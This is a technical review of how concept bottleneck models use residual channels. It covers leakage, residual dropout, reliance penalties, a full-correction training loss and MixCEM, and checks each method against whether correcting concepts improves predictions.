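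Decorrelating the residual from the concepts isn't necessary for concept corrections to work, because a predictor can ignore a residual that duplicates every concept. Debot and Marra also give a less obvious example using Concept Memory Reasoner, a model that learns a list of logical rules and uses its residual to select which rule to apply to the concepts. To remove the residual's influence, Debot and Marra apply all the rules together and answer yes if any rule gives yes.

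Suppose the answer is yes when two concepts, a and b, are both present or both absent. The model has two rules:

- Answer yes if a and b are both present.
- Answer yes if a and b are both absent.

The residual selects the "both present" rule when the model predicts that a is present, and the "both absent" rule otherwise. The selected rule always gives the same answer as the full list, so by this measure the predictions don't rely on the residual at all, even though it is an exact copy of a.

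If a penalty makes the residual independent of both concepts, the residual can only select a rule at random, because the concepts contain everything relevant to the answer. When a and b are independent coin flips and each rule is equally likely, accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. The penalty lowers accuracy without reducing the model's reliance on the residual.

The example is convincing about reliance, but it doesn't show that duplication is harmless when a user corrects a concept. Suppose a and b are both present, but the model predicts that a is absent. The residual selects the "both absent" rule, and the model wrongly answers no. If the user corrects a, the residual stays the same, so the model applies the same rule and still answers no, even though applying all the rules would now give the right answer. Predictions with and without the residual can therefore disagree after a correction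 even if they agree on every uncorrected case.

Debot and Marra also warn that separating the residual from the concepts can substantially reduce accuracy when the task predictor is simple. As in the XOR task, a linear predictor needs the residual to supply combinations of concepts such as "exactly one of a and b". A mutual-information penalty discourages these combinations, even though they add no information that the concepts lack. A covariance penalty is weaker and could allow them. If a and b are independent coin flips, for example, "exactly one of a and b" is uncorrelated with either concept, so the covariance penalty allows it and preserves accuracy.

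Making the residual independent of the concepts also does not guarantee that corrections help. Verghese and colleagues construct a model whose residual is exactly independent of the predicted concept, yet correcting that concept increases the error. Marcou and colleagues want the residual to keep some dependence on the concepts, so that correcting a concept can also update the residual.

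## Residual dropout and penalties on reliance

A residual can be independent of the named concepts and still determine most of the predictions. Some designers therefore train the task predictor to rely less on the residual, whatever it contains. They either switch the residual off at random during training or add a penalty when removing it would change the prediction.

### A residual for clothing

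*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) introduces a design called CREAM ("concept reasoning model"). The designer first draws a graph of which concepts may influence each other and which concepts may influence each class. The network's weight is fixed at zero wherever the graph has no connection.

The main example is Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Eight named concepts form a tree. Each picture shows either clothes or goods, and belongs to one of six finer types: tops, bottoms, dresses, outerwear, accessories or shoes. Of the concepts, only "tops" affects the score for "T-shirt", so a user who sees a wrong answer has few concepts to check.

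This concept set is incomplete because it doesn't distinguish T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, which are all tops, or sandals, sneakers and ankle boots, which are all shoes. Each of the other four classes has its own type. A predictor given only the true concepts can classify those four correctly but can do no better than chance among three classes for the other six, so its accuracy can't exceed 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 60%. A second version of the task adds three season concepts, which make the set complete.

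The residual has one number for each class, and each number affects only its own class's score. During training, the whole residual drops out with probability p. The table shows accuracy before any corrections. In the last column, the models use seven facial attributes from CelebA, such as high cheekbones, to predict whether a person is smiling.

| Model | Clothing, 8 concepts | Clothing, 11 concepts | CUB | Smiling |
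|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on true concepts | 60.0% | 100% | 100% | 84.5% |
| Ordinary network | 92.7% | 92.7% | 74.9% | 78.5% |
| Plain bottleneck | 91.2% | 92.0% | 73.8% | 79.3% |
| Plain bottleneck with residual | 91.0% | 92.2% | 74.4% | 79.6% |
| CREAM, no residual | 57.1% | 92.3% | 71.1% | 80.7% |
| CREAM with residual | 92.4% | 92.4% | 72.9% | 80.9% |

With eight concepts, the plain bottleneck's accuracy is 31 points above the 60% ceiling, so its soft scores must leak a lot of information. CREAM without a residual stays below the ceiling, mainly because it limits which concepts reach which class. Without those limits, accuracy rose to 67.6%, and it rose to 90.3% when the model also stopped treating the types as mutually exclusive.

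Kalampalikis and colleagues conclude that the limits prevent leakage entirely, but their test can't quite show that, because they count leakage only when accuracy exceeds the ceiling. Variation in the soft score for "tops" could still help to tell shirts from T-shirts, and they would miss the gain if wrongly predicted concepts kept total accuracy below 60%. The limits also require a task where experts know which concepts matter for which class. On CUB, the graph lets every concept influence every species.

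The residual adds 35 points to CREAM on the incomplete clothing task and brings it level with an ordinary network. On the other tasks it adds less than two points.

### What dropout does to the weights

With dropout, the average task loss for an image is

(1 − p) L_Y(f(ĉ, r), y) + p L_Y(f(ĉ, 0), y).

The first term is the loss with the residual on, and the second is the loss with it off. The second term encourages the predictor to put weight on the named concepts, and ordinary training of a hybrid has no such term.

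In the earlier example of a copied concept, the bias is −2 and weight decay splits a total weight of 4 evenly between the concept c and its copy in the residual. Correcting c therefore moves the score only to the decision boundary.

Now suppose the residual is dropped with probability p = 0.8. When the concept is present, the even split gives a score of +2 (log loss 0.13) with the residual on and 0 (log loss 0.69) with it off, so its average loss is 0.58. If all the weight is on c, the score is +2 and the loss is 0.13 in both cases. Training therefore moves weight back to c, and a correction flips the answer again.

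RandInt, which randomly corrects concepts during training, separates a concept from its copy in the residual only when the concept prediction was wrong, whereas residual dropout separates them in a fraction p of all training steps, however accurate the concept predictor is.

However, dropout doesn't stop the residual from overriding a correction. The predictor learns to work without the residual, but it can still use it when it is present, and the first term in the loss still rewards any use that improves the answer. A second copy of a concept in the residual can improve the answer by being right when the labelled one is wrong, or by making correct answers more confident.

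### Measuring the concepts' share

Kalampalikis and colleagues propose Concept Channel Importance (CCI) to measure how much a trained model uses its concepts. It adapts SAGE, a 2020 method that divides credit for a model's performance among its inputs.

Let v(S) be the amount by which the average loss falls when the predictor receives the inputs in S, compared with always giving its average prediction. There are only two inputs here, the concepts c and the residual r. One can add the concepts first, for a gain of v(c), or add them after the residual, for a gain of v(c, r) − v(r). The concepts' credit is the average of the two gains:

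φ_c = ½[v(c) + v(c, r) − v(r)], and CCI = φ_c / v(c, r).

A CCI of 1 means all the credit goes to the concepts, and 0 means none does. CCI can fall outside this range if the residual makes predictions worse, but that didn't happen in the experiments.

CCI can distinguish between the two possible residuals for CIFAR-100 even when accuracy is the same. Suppose a perfect predictor receives the superclass and a residual that gives only the position of the class within it. The superclass alone supplies 4.3 bits, the position alone 2.3 bits, and the two together 6.6 bits. The concepts' credit is ½[4.3 + 6.6 − 2.3] = 4.3 bits, so CCI is 4.3/6.6 = 0.65. If the residual instead identifies the class and the predictor uses nothing else, CCI is 0.

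Kalampalikis and colleagues recommend keeping CCI above 0.5 because they want the concepts to contribute at least as much as the residual. The threshold doesn't mark where corrections start to work, so corrections may still have little effect in a model that meets it.

Their main models pass easily:

| Task | Dropout rate | CCI | Accuracy lost by shuffling concepts | Accuracy lost by shuffling the residual |
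|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, 8 concepts | 0.9 | 0.80 | 59 points | 35 points |
| Clothing, 11 concepts | 0.8 | 0.94 | 72 points | 3 points |
| CUB | 0.8 | 0.96 | 72 points | 1 point |
| Smiling | 0.1 | 0.92 | 30 points | 1 point |

The last two columns come from a separate test, in which the researchers shuffled the concepts or the residual among the test images. On the incomplete clothing task, shuffling the residual lowers accuracy to about 57%, the same as CREAM without a residual. Shuffling the concepts lowers it to about 33%. If the residual only filled in what the concepts lack, the predictor would always follow the shuffled concepts and be right at most 22% of the time, which is how often two random images share a type. The other 11 points suggest that the residual sometimes overrides wrong concepts, and so duplicates part of their information.

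The design makes this likely, because the residual number for T-shirts is most useful if it is high for T-shirts and low for everything else, and such a number also indicates that the picture shows a top. Kalampalikis and colleagues did find that the residual numbers varied a lot for T-shirts, shirts and ankle boots, which the concepts can't identify, and hardly at all for trousers and dresses, which they can. In the smiling model, the single residual number did not vary at all, so the accuracy came from the concepts alone.

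### Raising the dropout rate

Kalampalikis and colleagues trained models with dropout rates from 0.0001 to 0.99. Higher rates raised CCI, and models with almost no dropout had a CCI below 0.5. Models needed more dropout by the shuffling test than by CCI. In the shuffling test, the concepts began to matter more than the residual at a dropout rate of about 0.75 with eight clothing concepts and 0.3 with eleven. The researchers suggest a default rate of 0.8.

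On the complete clothing task, models trained with different dropout rates all became more accurate as more concepts were corrected, and accuracy rose more steeply in models with a higher CCI. This is good evidence that dropout makes corrections more effective when the concept set is complete.

On the incomplete clothing task, the plain bottleneck lost accuracy with each correction until it fell to the 60% ceiling, because the true values erased the leaked information. CREAM kept the missing information in its residual, which corrections don't change, and its accuracy improved. It also needed fewer corrections, since only the six finer types feed into the answer directly. These types are mutually exclusive, so a user who names the right one corrects all six at once. On CUB, correcting about 20 groups of mutually exclusive concepts helped almost as much as correcting 90 concepts one by one.

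Correcting "clothes" or "goods" had much less effect and barely changed accuracy. These concepts can affect the answer only by changing the predicted type, so the researchers worked backwards from the corrected value to the hidden numbers behind it, then recomputed the types. They attribute the small effect partly to numerical problems with the backward step and partly to the model predicting each type mostly from its own hidden numbers. In that case, the link from "clothes" to "tops" exists in the graph but has little effect on the prediction, much as a named concept has little effect when the residual dominates.

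Higher dropout rates slightly reduced accuracy when the concepts were complete. When they were incomplete, CREAM still matched an ordinary network at a dropout rate close to 1, which surprised the researchers. The loss formula may explain this. Even if the residual is rarely on, it lowers the loss in the steps when it is on by supplying what the concepts lack, and the second term doesn't penalize it for doing so. With enough training, a residual that is on 1% of the time can learn the same information as one that is always on, and at test time it is on for every image.

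Kalampalikis and colleagues also removed groups of concepts from CUB. Accuracy stayed nearly the same until more than 55% of the concepts were gone. At a dropout rate of 0.1, CCI fell below 0.5 once about 40% were missing. At a rate of 0.8, it stayed above 0.5 with only about a tenth of the concepts left. This shows that dropout keeps the predictor using the concepts it has, but they didn't test corrections. A model with 11 concepts for 200 species may use all of them and still leave a user little to correct.

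### Residuals on unfamiliar images

A predictor that has learned to work without its residual has another advantage when test images differ from the training images. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) added noise to images and then corrected the concepts. With every concept corrected, plain bottlenecks were as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, but concept embedding models were still much less accurate on the noisy images.

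The difference arises because a correction in a plain bottleneck replaces a score with a constant, so after enough corrections the predictor receives nothing that depends on the noise. In an embedding model or a hybrid, information from the image remains after the correction. If the image is unlike the training data, that information may be unlike anything the predictor has learned to use. The researchers call this leakage poisoning.

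Their own model, MixCEM, gives each concept state a fixed vector and adds a residual vector computed from the image. It multiplies the residual vector by 1 − H(p̂), where p̂ is the predicted probability of the concept and H(p̂) is the entropy of that prediction in bits. The residual keeps 92% of its size at a probability of 0.99 and 53% at 0.9, and it disappears at 0.5. The researchers chose this rule because concept predictions were less certain on noisy images. MixCEM also drops residual vectors at random during training, so the predictor learns to use the fixed vectors on their own. Correcting concepts substantially improved its accuracy on both familiar and shifted images.

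The rule depends on the model being uncertain when it should be. A network can be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar image, and the residual then keeps most of its influence. The probabilities are adjusted after training to reduce this risk.

### Two modes and a score

Debot and Marra measure reliance on the residual by comparing two ways of running the same model. In default mode, the model computes the residual from the image as usual:

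p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) p(z | x) p(y | c, z),

where z is the residual and the sum runs over all values of c and z. In bottleneck mode, they replace p(z | x) with a distribution p(z) that doesn't depend on the image. Information about the image can then reach the answer only through the concepts.

The Sidechannel Independence Score, or SIS, is the share of inputs on which the two modes give the same answer:

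SIS = E[1(y_default = y_bottleneck)],

where 1(·) is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. A score of 100% means that removing the residual never changes the answer.

The score needs only a test set, so it comes with a sampling error. For n independent test cases, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured score is off by ε or more to 2e^(−2nε²). The paper says that a measured score of 60% on 1,000 cases gives a 95% interval from 58% to 62%, but this is wrong. Setting the bound to 0.05 gives

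ε = √(ln 40 / 2,000) ≈ 0.043,

so the interval runs from about 55.7% to 64.3%. An error of two points either way would need about 4,600 cases.

The score is also easy to misread. On a yes-or-no task with equally common answers, two unrelated sets of predictions agree half the time, so a score of 60% is only slightly above chance. But a model that gives the same answer to every input scores 100%.

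An incomplete concept set also limits how high the score of an accurate model can be. Whenever default mode is right and bottleneck mode is wrong, the two disagree. The share of disagreements is therefore at least the difference in accuracy between the modes:

SIS ≤ 1 − (accuracy in default mode − accuracy in bottleneck mode).

On the incomplete clothing task, a model with 92% accuracy can't score above 68% if its concepts alone allow at most 60% accuracy. A higher score would require lower accuracy or leakage in the concept scores.

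### Penalising disagreement

The score itself can't serve as a training loss, because it counts matching answers and so gives no gradient. Debot and Marra instead penalise the distance between the probabilities that the two modes assign to the answer. Training minimises

−log p(y | c, x) − α log p(c | x) + β D,

where D is that distance, α sets the weight of the concept labels and β sets the weight of the penalty. When they use the penalty, they also train the replacement residual p(z), which for most of their models is a single learned vector.

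Dropout trains the predictor to find the right answer without the residual, whereas the penalty trains it to give the same answer with and without the residual. The penalty therefore discourages the predictor from relying on the residual even when the residual improves the answer.

In their experiments, Debot and Marra didn't let the task loss change the concept predictor. They trained one set of models on CelebA to predict whether a face is labelled male, young or attractive, using attributes such as blond hair as concepts. These concepts are incomplete. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores. The penalty raised the scores but reduced accuracy by an amount that depends on β.

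The other task, MNIST-Addition, is to add the handwritten digits shown in two pictures. The concepts record which digit each picture shows, so they are sufficient to determine the sum. Models trained only for accuracy still had low scores, even when their task predictor was a neural network that could have added the digits from the concepts alone. With the penalty, these flexible models were highly accurate and hardly used the residual.

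The low scores may be partly due to the test itself. For models trained without the penalty, Debot and Marra usually replaced the residual with its average over the training images. A neural network may never have received a residual like that average, so it could give odd answers even if it normally relied little on the residual. The models with the penalty had been trained with the vector that replaced their residual. It would be fairer to also train a replacement vector for the unpenalised models, with everything else fixed.

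The clearest example of a small loss in accuracy is a CelebA model with a linear task predictor. Its best version with the penalty reached 84.75% accuracy, compared with 84.94% without it. To predict "young", the unpenalised model put many of its largest weights on residual units. The penalised model put large weights on named concepts such as grey hair, and the total weight shifted from the residual to the concepts.

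These weights are easier to read than a score, but they can mislead because a residual unit with a small weight can still take large values. Agreement between the two modes doesn't have this problem because it depends on the model's answers.

Debot and Marra also found that stronger penalties made intervention curves steeper. We would expect this if the predictor had been getting information from the residual that the concepts also contain.

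### The penalty compared with dropout and "detach"

Debot and Marra compared their penalty with two other ways to encourage a model to use its concepts, on CelebA, using a hybrid with a neural task predictor. One drops the whole residual at random, as in CREAM. The other, which they call "detach", is based on the training method of Shang and colleagues, in which the residual learns only to improve on the prediction from the concepts alone.

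Dropout and "detach" both raised the score less than the penalty did. Dropout could not raise it further without losing accuracy, and "detach" raised it only slightly.

This fits how the methods train, since both make the concept part a good predictor on its own but neither limits how often the residual changes that part's answer. With an incomplete concept set, the residual can improve many answers, so the two modes continue to disagree. The same thing happened in CREAM, which kept the accuracy of an ordinary network at dropout rates close to 1. Dropout is better for designers who want to keep that accuracy, and the penalty is better for those willing to lose some of it for answers that depend only on named concepts.

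The comparison is narrow. The dropout version used none of CREAM's graph, and the "detach" version didn't turn its residual directions into named concepts, which was the main aim of the original. The comparison measured accuracy and agreement between the modes, but not the effect of corrections.

### Why a simple predictor needs its residual

A linear task predictor is easy to read because a person can see the weight on each concept. But it can't compute every answer that the concepts determine, such as "exactly one of a and b" in the XOR (exclusive-or) task.

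A linear predictor answers yes when w₁a + w₂b + k is above zero. To be right in all four cases, it needs

- w₁ + k > 0, since only a is true,
- w₂ + k > 0, since only b is true,
- k < 0, since neither is true,
- w₁ + w₂ + k < 0, since both are true.

Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2k > 0, and adding the last two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2k < 0. These can't both be true, so the predictor gets at least one case wrong. If the four cases are equally common, its accuracy is at most 75%.

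In Debot and Marra's example, the residual solves this with one unit that is 1 when a is true and b is false, and another that is 1 when b is true and a is false. The predictor adds the two and outputs yes if either is 1. The output is always right when the network predicts the concepts correctly, but the predictor no longer needs to give the named concepts any weight. If it gives them none, correcting a or b does not change the output.

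With a different residual, some corrections would change the answer. Let r be 1 when the network predicts both concepts to be true, and use the score a + b − 2r − ½. This predictor is just as accurate. Suppose a is true, b is false, and the model wrongly predicts that a is false. The score is −½, so the answer is no. Correcting a raises the score to +½, which changes the answer to yes, the correct answer.

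Now suppose both concepts are true and the model makes the same error on a. The score is +½, so the model outputs yes when the correct answer is no. Correcting a raises the score to 1½, because r is still 0, so the answer is still wrong and the model is more confident in it. With this residual, correcting a fixes the answer only when b is false.

A penalty on disagreement can't remove this need for a residual. If default mode is always right and bottleneck mode is right at most 75% of the time, the score can't exceed 75%. On MNIST-Addition, Debot and Marra found that models with linear predictors were either accurate but almost entirely dependent on the residual, or independent of it but very inaccurate.

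That result depends partly on the models having a separate yes-or-no output for each possible sum. For the output "the sum is 9", the pairs (4, 5) and (5, 4) should give yes, while (4, 4) and (5, 5) should give no. A linear score adds one weight for the first digit and one for the second. The two "yes" pairs together contain the same digits in the same places as the two "no" pairs, so their scores have the same total and, as in the exclusive-or problem, the output can't be right for all four.

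If the model instead picked the sum with the highest score, a linear predictor could add the digits perfectly. For digits a and b, let the score of each possible sum s be

2sa + 2sb − s² = (a + b)² − (s − a − b)².

The left side is a weight for each of the two digits plus a constant, so a linear predictor can compute it. The right side is highest when s = a + b. So for this task, changing the output rule would remove the need for a residual without making the predictor harder to read. This change wouldn't help with exclusive-or, which has only two possible answers.

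Another option is to use a more flexible predictor that is still readable. Concept Memory Reasoner, the rule-based model, could in theory have learned enough rules to add the digits, but in the experiments it didn't. Debot and Marra then gave it rules from a decision tree trained on the true concepts and let it learn three more. This version reached near-perfect accuracy and hardly relied on its residual.

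### Good corrections with heavy reliance

Low reliance and effective corrections are different goals. Debot and Marra note that a model can use its concepts heavily, and so respond well to corrections, even when its residual carries a lot of information about the answer. They add that the effect of corrections also depends on the architecture and on whether the corrected values resemble those the predictor received in training.

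The CIFAR-100 model with the mutual-information penalty is a real example of a predictor that relies on the residual for missing information and still responds to corrections. True concepts helped it more than they helped any other hybrid that Zabounidis and colleagues tested on that dataset, but random residuals lowered its accuracy from 60% to 11%. Its two modes must therefore disagree on at least about half of the images, so its score is at most about 51%.

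The reverse can also happen. In the earlier example with two logical rules, the score was 100%, but a correction left the wrong rule in place.

The MNIST-Addition results suggest that the same penalty can serve both goals when the concepts are complete and the predictor is flexible enough. When the concepts omit information the task needs, the penalty discourages useful information in the residual as much as copies of the concepts. On the eight-concept clothing task, a penalty strong enough to make the modes always agree would limit accuracy to about 60%, even though a residual that only distinguished shirts from T-shirts would not weaken a correction to "tops".

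## Training on the fully corrected bottleneck

Espinosa Zarlenga proposes penalising the errors that the model still makes once every named concept has its true value, instead of penalising reliance on the residual. In the same 2026 position paper, Espinosa Zarlenga argues against the common view that designers should remove leakage wherever they can.

### The argument

The argument has four steps:

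1. Real concept sets are usually incomplete.
2. An accurate model then needs information from the input that the true concepts don't contain.
3. This leakage is benign if the residual holds all the missing information, and if each concept's own information stays where a correction can change it.
4. Suitable training makes the task predictor use the concepts, even beside a large residual.

By definition, an incomplete concept set lacks some of the information needed for the task. Whether the model should get that information from outside the concepts depends on what the user wants. Espinosa Zarlenga assumes that losing accuracy is highly undesirable even if the model becomes easier to interpret, and cites user studies in support. A hospital that has to justify every decision might accept lower accuracy for a model that is easier to interpret. Most of the dispute, though, is about what makes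 leakage benign and whether training can produce benign leakage.

### Sufficiency and localization

The definition splits the representation of each concept i into C̄ᵢ, the part that a correction replaces, and a residual part Rᵢ. In a hybrid, C̄ᵢ is the concept's score, and all the concepts share one residual R. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)
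- Localization: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

C₋ᵢ stands for the true values of all concepts except i, and Ĉ₋ᵢ for the model's representations of them. Sufficiency means that, given the true concepts, the residual provides as much information about the answer as the whole image does. Localization means that a concept's score adds as much information to the rest of the bottleneck as the true concept adds to the other true concepts. The score adds nothing if the residual already contains a copy of it.

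The two residuals for CIFAR-100 are both sufficient, but only one meets the localization requirement. If the model perfectly predicts the superclass, treated as a single concept with 20 values, another 2.3 bits are needed to identify the class. A residual that gives only the position of the class within its superclass supplies those bits, and the superclass score adds 4.3 bits to the residual, as localization requires. A residual that identifies the class outright also supplies the 2.3 bits, but the superclass score adds nothing to it.

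Localization can fail to detect a copy when concepts overlap. CIFAR-100's superclasses are 20 yes-or-no concepts, and any 19 of them determine the last. Each true concept therefore adds 0 bits to the others, so the score required for localization is 0 bits. The residual that identifies the class then passes the localization test for every concept. Treating the superclass as one concept solves this case, but the full CUB set may have the same problem, since the other concepts often identify the species without the one being tested.

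Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the two conditions can't guarantee that corrections help, because that also depends on the task predictor. A hybrid trained in the ordinary way might meet both conditions and still not use its concepts to make predictions. The paper calls the conditions necessary for a model that is both accurate and correctable. That seems too strong, because a predictor can respond to corrections even when the residual holds a copy of the concept information, as long as it doesn't use that copy. Verghese and colleagues, who include Espinosa Zarlenga, later proved that corrections can do harm even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency almost holds.

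*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Benign Leakage in Static Concept Embedding Models* uses "benign leakage" differently, to mean a limited amount of input information that the designers add to fixed concept vectors. This definition concerns how much information enters, whereas Espinosa Zarlenga's concerns where the information is located.

### The full-correction loss

For a hybrid, the full-correction loss is

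L_int = E[L_Y(f(c, r(x)), y)].

The predictor f receives the true concepts c and the residual r(x) that the network computes from the image. Training minimises

L_Y + λL_C + λ_int L_int,

so the model also learns to answer from its own predicted concepts. The extra term needs only one more pass through f. Adding it to a concept embedding model lengthened training by about 10%.

Suppose that, in the earlier example of a concept and its copy in the residual, the concept is present but the model predicts 0. The ordinary log loss is 2.13 however the weight is split between the two. After a correction, the loss is 0.69 with an even split and 0.13 with all the weight on the named concept. In this example, L_int therefore favours the named concept.

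As with RandInt, the pressure comes only from images where the model mispredicts the concept, so the weight on L_int matters. With λ_int = 5, the loss on the corrected bottleneck counts five times as much as the loss on the uncorrected one. RandInt, at its usual probability of 0.25, gives a concept's true value only a third of the weight of its predicted value, and it almost never corrects all the concepts at once.

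Havasi et al. and Zabounidis et al. had already trained predictors on true concepts and a residual, in effect using L_int without the ordinary task loss.

### Why the loss brings in missing information

Espinosa Zarlenga proves that, under certain assumptions, minimising L_int is the same as maximising sufficiency. When L_Y is the usual cross-entropy loss, L_int has two parts. One is the uncertainty about the answer that remains given the true concepts and the residual, H(Y | C, R). The other measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the correct ones for those inputs. If the predictor can represent the correct probabilities exactly, the second part can fall to zero, and the lowest possible loss is

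H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

H(Y | C) depends only on the data, so the network can reduce the lowest possible loss only by raising I(Y; R | C), the information about the class that the residual adds to the true concepts. This information is at most I(Y; X | C). On CIFAR-100, the lowest possible loss is 2.3 bits with an empty residual and falls to 0 as the residual comes to distinguish the five classes within each superclass.

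Real training meets the proof's assumptions only roughly. The main experiments use a linear predictor, which can't represent every relation between concepts, residual and answer. The proof also concerns the average loss over all possible data, whereas a network trains on a limited sample and could lower L_int by memorising it. The proof further assumes that a corrected bottleneck consists of the true concepts and a separate residual. Hybrids are built this way, but some models mix the two in one vector.

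More importantly, the result doesn't rule out a residual that duplicates information in the concepts. L_int falls to 0 whether the residual gives the position within a superclass or identifies the class itself. The theorem explains why L_int helps accuracy when concepts are missing, but not why the predictor would use the concepts.

### The simplicity hypothesis

Espinosa Zarlenga's hypothesized explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simpler solutions when several fit the data. If the predictor reads the true concept values, the residual needs to encode only the information they lack. Without localization, the network has to predict each concept, encode it again in the residual, and still encode the missing information. The first solution looks simpler, so a heavy weight on L_int should lead training towards it.

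It may not always be simpler, though, because recognising a tiger might be easier for an image network than learning that a tiger is the fourth of five large carnivores. In the CIFAR-100 experiment of Zabounidis and colleagues, training on true concepts with an ordinary residual produced a model that hardly needed the superclass. Supplying true superclasses still raised its accuracy, so a rising intervention curve is weak evidence of localization.

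### A hybrid with 500 free neurons

The main experiments use the reduced CUB set, whose 22 concepts describe the bill, head, breast, wings and tail. With ordinary training, small hybrids remained correctable, but a hybrid with 500 free neurons did not. Joint bottlenecks with unbounded scores also responded poorly to correction, as did concept embedding models without RandInt.

Espinosa Zarlenga then added L_int, trying weights of 1, 5 and 10, and kept the weight that gave the best intervention curve on separate validation images, which was 5 for the large hybrid. The large hybrid's accuracy now rose clearly as users corrected concepts. The table compares it with an independent bottleneck, which has no residual.

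| Measure | Hybrid with L_int | Independent bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before correction | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Average concept ROC-AUC | 93.65% | 93.90% |

The hybrid predicts its named concepts about as well as the plain model and correctly identifies far more birds. After several corrections, it is also more accurate than the independent bottleneck with all 22 concepts corrected. The residual must therefore supply information that the true concepts lack, and correcting the concepts doesn't remove it.

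Two models can have similar concept scores and still use their concepts differently, so the earlier comparison of the five largest weights for each species is more useful here. L_int raised the large hybrid's average overlap with the independent bottleneck from 2.01 inputs to 4.31, close to the 4.45 for two independent bottlenecks. Five inputs picked at random from the hybrid's 522 would share an average of about 0.05 inputs with the independent bottleneck's top five. The hybrid's overlap also stayed close to that of two independent bottlenecks when the comparison covered more or fewer than five weights.

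This is good evidence that L_int moved weight back to the named concepts, but it leaves out most of the residual. If each of 500 free neurons added only 0.05 to the right species' score, together they would add 25, more than the 15 from five concepts that each added 3. Giving the model another bird's concepts, as Zabounidis and colleagues did, would test more directly how often the residual determines the answer.

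Espinosa Zarlenga found similar improvements on four other tasks:

- CUB with all 312 original concepts, some of them noisy
- CIFAR-10 with 143 automatically generated concepts
- AwA2 with nine of its 85 concepts
- SUN Attributes, a set of scene photographs with 102 concepts and 717 classes

The benefit was clearest in hybrids and embedding models, where a correction leaves the extra information in place. On the reduced AwA2 set, L_int also made plain joint bottlenecks more accurate than independent ones before correction, but the joint bottlenecks' accuracy then fell as users corrected concepts. SUN has only about 20 images per class, which a residual can easily memorise, so some of the SUN models were also trained with 75% of their residual neurons dropped at random to prevent this.

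### Training without a concept loss

Espinosa Zarlenga trained a network with no concept loss. The experiment assigned each concept one of 22 neurons in the layer before the answer. L_int replaced these neurons' values with the true concepts and trained the network to give the right answer. Setting the neurons to the true values at test time then raised accuracy on CUB. The neurons also predicted their assigned concepts with an average ROC-AUC of 80.79%, even though no loss term trained them to do so.

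The network did receive information from concept labels, because L_int puts the true values into the task predictor. The alignment probably arises because the predictor uses the same weights in both passes. Once those weights suit the true value of "long bill", the ordinary task loss is lower when the assigned neuron produces a similar value. The alignment supports the idea that training on corrections encourages localization. But the neurons are much less accurate than those of the hybrid with a concept loss (93.65%), so they would often mislead a person reading them.

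### Answers that the concepts don't explain

A common objection is that a user who reads the named concepts can't reconstruct reasoning that runs through the residual. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete concept set, and that a partial explanation is still useful. A plain bottleneck would explain its answers no better and would be much less accurate.

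This reply conflates explaining why a bird belongs to a species with explaining how a model reached its answer. Twenty-two concepts may not be enough for the first, whichever model uses them. But a plain bottleneck with hard concepts computes its output from those 22 values alone, so a user can follow every step, even when the answer is wrong. Part of the hybrid's calculation is hidden. For at least 26% of all test birds, the hybrid is right where the independent bottleneck is wrong, and the user has little way to tell how much the residual contributed to each answer.

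Espinosa Zarlenga also calls many claims about interpretability unfalsifiable because they don't define the term. This is fair to say of some papers, but Debot and Marra's Sidechannel Independence Score provides a measurable definition. If the hybrid's concepts alone are no more accurate than the independent bottleneck, the hybrid's score can't exceed about 74%. Someone who needs predictions that depend only on named concepts therefore has a definite reason to prefer the less accurate model.

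### Corrections on unfamiliar images

The other serious objection is leakage poisoning, which comes from Espinosa Zarlenga's own earlier work. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added noise to bird photographs in the form of black and white specks, changing up to 10% of the pixel values. With every CUB concept corrected, a plain bottleneck identified 98% of the birds in both the clean and the noisy images. The accuracy of a post-hoc bottleneck with a residual fell from 88% on clean images to 50% on noisy ones.

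The position paper accepts that such safety concerns are legitimate but doesn't try to answer them. It treats shortcut learning, the main concern it lists, as a general weakness of neural networks. The noise result is harder to dismiss as a general weakness, because the plain bottleneck was also a neural network and recovered completely.

L_int trains the predictor with true concepts and residuals from familiar images, so it doesn't directly train the predictor to handle misleading residuals. The experiments with L_int also used ordinary test images, so they can't show whether the 500-neuron hybrid would remain correctable on noisy ones.

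For such cases, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose that after a user corrects some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that knows only the corrected values. On CIFAR-100, for example, knowing only the true superclass allows 20% accuracy. A model that scores below 20% on noisy photographs after the superclass is corrected would be more accurate if it used only the superclass and ignored the photographs.

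### How MixCEM limits the damage

Their remedy, MixCEM, shrinks the residual when a concept prediction is uncertain. Its training also includes a loss on the fixed concept vectors alone:

L_Y(f(ĉ), y) + λL_C + λ_p L_Y(f(c̄), y).

Here ĉ is the ordinary bottleneck, and c̄ contains only the fixed vectors that match the true concepts. The last term resembles L_int but removes the residual. On CIFAR-100, L_int could fall to 0 with a good residual, but this term couldn't fall below the 2.3 bits missing from the concepts. The term trains the predictor to get as much information as it can from the concepts, so that it can rely on them when the residual shrinks.

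On clean images from the reduced CUB set, MixCEM reached 74.5% accuracy before correction, compared with 72.1% for a hybrid and 56.5% for a plain bottleneck. Among the tested models suited to incomplete concepts, only MixCEM usually met the minimum standard on noisy images. It fell below that standard on CIFAR-10 and briefly on CelebA, where the concept labels are unreliable.

MixCEM also did better under other changes. When the researchers shrank images to a quarter of their size and corrected every concept, MixCEM was up to about 20 percentage points more accurate than concept embedding models. In another test, models were trained to judge the sum of 11 handwritten digits, five of which were named concepts, and then tested on digits from photographs of house numbers. With all five concepts corrected, MixCEM's AUC was about 31 points higher than the concept embedding model's. That gap probably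 overstates MixCEM's advantage, because the researchers struggled to make the embedding model work on this task. MixCEM's lead over a version of the embedding model trained specifically for corrections was about seven points.

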